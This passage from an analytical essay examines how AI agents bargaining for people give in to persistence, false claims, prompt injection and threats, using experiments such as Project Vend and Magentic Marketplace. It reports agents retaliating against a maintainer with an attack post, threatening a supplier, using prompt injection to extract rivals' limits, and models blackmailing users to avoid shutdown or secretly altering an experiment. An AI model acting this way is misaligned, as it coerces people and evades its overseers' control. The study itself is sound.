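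Delegation also makes weaknesses more profitable for other people to exploit. A trick for talking a shop assistant into a discount works only on her, but a trick that works on a language model may work wherever companies use that model. Suppose it takes $1,000 worth of effort to find wording that gets $5 off. The wording would save a customer $250 a year with an assistant who serves them 50 times a year, but it could bring in $500,000 if used on a model that handles 100,000 similar sales.

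Other people can also study an agent with little effort before they bargain with it for real. Suppose an agent will pay any whole-dollar price up to a secret limit between $1 and $128. A seller can find the limit in seven conversations by halving the range each time, if the agent forgets each conversation and the seller can back out before the sale.

However, easy testing helps agents that stand firm, even though it hurts those that give in. A rival can learn that a firm agent won't give in by trying a threat on a copy of it a hundred times, whereas the tenant could not deter a neighbour who had never heard of her policy.

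### A shopkeeper that could not say no

In 2025 Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, helped set it up. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of the experiment, which used newer models than the first.

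Anthropic reports that in the first phase, employees talked Claudius into handing out many discount codes. Other customers then used those discounts to argue down prices it had already quoted them. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee asked whether a 25 per cent staff discount made sense when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

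The employee had given Claudius a good reason to change its policy, and nobody seems to have given it a good reason to change back. Giving in to persistence is neither a principled concession nor capitulation as defined here, because the request has neither a valid claim nor a threat behind it. But it affects later behaviour in the same way as capitulation, because if a shop gives discounts to people who ask repeatedly, people will learn to ask repeatedly.

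Even a small chance of giving in to a repeated request adds up. If each request has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, a customer who asks for a discount ten times has a 40 per cent chance of getting it, and one who asks twenty times has a 64 per cent chance. The agent can prevent this by recording its answer and changing it only when the customer adds something new.

Customers can make up the new information they give an agent. In the second phase, the staff voted on a name for an AI manager that Anthropic was about to place above Claudius. One employee claimed that everyone in their part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. Claudius accepted this without evidence. Someone then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business. The people running the project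 had to take the position back from him.

On another occasion, Claudius and the AI manager were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts for onions, and they dropped the plan, which was a sensible response to a good reason. But in both cases Claudius changed course because of what someone told it, and an agent that doesn't check such claims can't tell a real law from an imaginary vote.

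An agent cannot check every claim, because checking takes time and money. Suppose customers ask for $20 refunds on items they say were faulty, and each story costs $3 to check. Checking them all is worthwhile if more than 15 per cent are false. The share of false stories will rise if customers learn that the agent never checks.

An agent that concedes because it believes a lie would have been right to concede if the claim had been true, so it needs better evidence. An agent that gives in to threats needs a different policy.

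### False claims in a simulated market

Some models are much harder to fool than others. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 and 300. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with live music. The customer's agent had to find a business that offered everything the customer wanted, talk to that business's agent and pay as little as possible.

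In one set of tests, a business put misleading text in its description, such as invented awards, a false claim of 50,000 satisfied customers, or a warning that nearby restaurants had contaminated food. Some descriptions used prompt injection, which is text made to look like an instruction from the people in charge of the agent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, though strong prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

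Models that resisted lies could still bargain badly. Every model chose the first proposal it received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was hard to fool, took the first proposal every time in some tests. A buyer's no-deal point depends on what else is available, so a buyer that never considers a second offer gives up much of its bargaining power. Sellers then have more reason to answer quickly than to lower their prices.

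When Bansal and colleagues gave agents a hundred search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents with more results talked to more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

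Threats seem to work less well on models than lies do. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, told one model to influence another by persuasion, deception or coercion. In tests where the second model had to approve or reject a request, approvals rose by about 31 percentage points with deception, 19 with persuasion and 6 with coercion. When two agents arranged a meeting for their users, deception again worked best, while talks that broke down largely cancelled out the gains from persuasion and coercion.

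Some of these increases may come from persistence, because the model applying pressure could try again after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision. The threatened models never cited the threat as their reason for approving a request, so it is hard to tell from outside whether they approved because of it.

### Does it pay to bargain hard?

A competition led by researchers at MIT in early 2025 tested the common idea that an AI agent should negotiate ruthlessly because software has no feelings to hurt. In it, 253 people wrote instructions for agents, all of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). Each agent then bargained with every other over the sale of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer, for a total of more than 180,000 negotiations (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*).

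The researchers scored each set of instructions for warmth and for dominance. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but gained less from each one, while dominant agents gained more per deal. In the tenancy and job negotiations, the warmer agents still earned more points overall. For example, an agent that gains $40 in 90 per cent of its negotiations averages $36, while one that gains $50 in 60 per cent of them averages $30.

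Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay however badly the other treats it. Times Travel was in that position with its airline. The competition shows only a correlation between warmth and success, and people who wrote friendly instructions may have written better ones in other ways.

Anthropic tried something similar with real goods in December 2025. It gave 69 employees $100 each, and Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded on Slack without consulting them, and one agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

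Anthropic ran three other versions of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four versions, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. One seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

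The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Many prices for a used bicycle look fair, and a principal normally sees only one of them. She may therefore be satisfied with an agent that concedes too easily, even if she looks at every deal.

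This was a small experiment among colleagues who had little reason to exploit one another. Companies that sell to strangers will have stronger motives.

### When the agent applies the pressure

The agent that claimed the most value in the MIT competition did so by using prompt injection to trick other agents into revealing what they would accept. Whenever one of them then offered less, it asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" It made no threats, but the other agents were bargaining with their limits known. They rated the experience so poorly that it ranked in the bottom 4 per cent on that measure. The overall winner planned its negotiations privately, took precautions against such tricks and reached a deal 81 per cent of the time.

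An agent may also threaten someone over a grievance it has invented. In March 2025 Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee pointed this out, Anthropic reports, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. A shop is free to change suppliers, but Andon Labs could not have settled a baseless complaint by offering better terms.

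In a more serious case in February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun sent a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI act with broad permissions. The change responded to a request that the project had labelled as a good first task for newcomers (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the agent's submission. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

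In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the post an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. It was not quite a threat in the sense used here, because the agent did the harm without first saying what would happen if he refused. But maintainers who want to reject an agent's code now have some idea of what may follow.

The post also included an argument that a project should judge code by its quality. Shambaugh replied that matplotlib requires a human involved in new contributions, to limit the work for volunteers. He had also set this task aside for a beginner to learn from, and had spent longer writing it up than making the change himself would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having. One reader objected that they should have rejected the code for that reason from the start. This is a fair criticism of how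 they handled it, but it gave them no reason to accept the code, so accepting it after the attack would have been giving in.

It is less clear who was applying the pressure. According to a copy of a later post by Shambaugh on Longterm Wiki, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after it published the attack. Before this, Shambaugh had thought that a person might have told the agent to retaliate, or that the behaviour might have grown out of the file that defines its personality, which the agent can edit. He thought it made little difference, since either way people can now produce such attacks in large numbers without anyone tracing them. 404 Media was more sceptical about how much such agents do on their own, and noted that people had been posing as AIs on a social network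 meant for agents.

The answer does matter for deterrence, because an operator who planned the attack can learn that it failed, while an agent that keeps no record of earlier attempts cannot. Agents also make this kind of threat easier to believe. A person would have to spend hours researching and writing an attack on a stranger, so the target may doubt they will bother, but an agent can do it with almost no effort. The harm is real, since about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

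In laboratory tests in 2025, models from several companies blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in preventing this in the original tests. The paper's newer simulations found other problems, such as a model that secretly altered an experiment it objected to. The researchers were deliberately looking for failures, so their results do not show how often failures happen in ordinary use.

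### Refuse, decide or ask

Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its models. Lynch and colleagues note that Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini. Under the lines they quote from Claude's constitution, Claude must not try to deceive or manipulate the people it works for, or secretly withhold effort on their tasks. An agent that followed these lines would not hide from its principal that it had given in to a threat. They don't settle whether it should give in, but the principal can settle in advance how that is decided, by giving the agent a fixed rule, letting it use its judgment or telling it to ask.

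Suppose a supplier tells a bakery's agent that deliveries will stop tomorrow unless the bakery pays an extra $200. Losing the deliveries would cost the bakery $1,000. The agent receives 100 such messages. In 30 of them, the supplier cannot afford to deliver at the old price, so the message is a warning in Schelling's sense. In the other 70, the supplier is bluffing and will deliver anyway. The agent misjudges one case in five. The bakery's owner misjudges only one in ten, but each question the agent asks her takes up $50 worth of her time.

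| Policy | Total cost with 70 bluffs | Total cost with 350 bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $20,000 | $76,000 |
| Always refuse | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| The agent decides | $13,600 | $24,800 |
| The owner decides | $14,800 | $34,400 |

With 70 bluffs, the agent does best by using its own judgment. It pays 24 of the honest suppliers and 14 of the bluffers, and loses deliveries six times. But a bluff that works one time in five is worth trying, and suppliers can try it on every bakery that uses the same model. Once there are more than 480 bluffs, always refusing becomes the cheapest policy, because refused bluffs cost nothing.

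The case for a fixed rule is strongest when many people can exploit the agent's mistakes. A rule also protects an agent from clever arguments and repeated requests. Claudius did better after Anthropic made it follow a procedure for every new product request, including checking prices and delivery times before it answered. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

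A fixed rule hurts honest people. In the example, the bakery loses 30 deliveries that it could have kept for $200 each. A rule against giving in to threats also requires the agent to recognise a threat, which takes the kind of judgment that the rule was supposed to replace. A spending limit is easier to apply, but it will block some fair deals above the limit and won't prevent bad deals below it.

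An agent that uses its judgment can tell an honest supplier from a bluffer at least some of the time, and it can respond to good reasons that nobody foresaw, such as the law on onions. But other people can exploit that judgment by testing different stories until one succeeds, then using that story again.

An agent that does not know how much its principal would pay can ask her. Bansal and colleagues favour keeping people involved in high-stakes transactions, and Anthropic says that the agents in its market, which never consulted anyone, are not a model for real use. It adds that the legal framework for agents that trade on people's behalf does not yet exist, so a principal may find it hard to undo a bad deal.

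A second opinion is worth much less to an agent if whatever fooled the first agent will also fool the second. Claudius had to refer requests for lenient treatment to the AI manager, which approved them about eight times as often as it refused them. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model.

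Referral also weakens the agent's bargaining position. An agent with a fixed limit is like Schelling's house buyer after his bet. If the agent can ask its principal for permission to pay more, the seller has a reason to hold out until it does.

A principal can combine these policies according to what is at stake. In the bakery example, asking the owner costs $50 and reduces the chance of a mistake by 10 percentage points, so it is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than $500 on average. A fixed rule makes more sense for small, frequent requests, such as requests for discounts, because the owner cannot answer them all and customers have many chances to learn what fools the agent.
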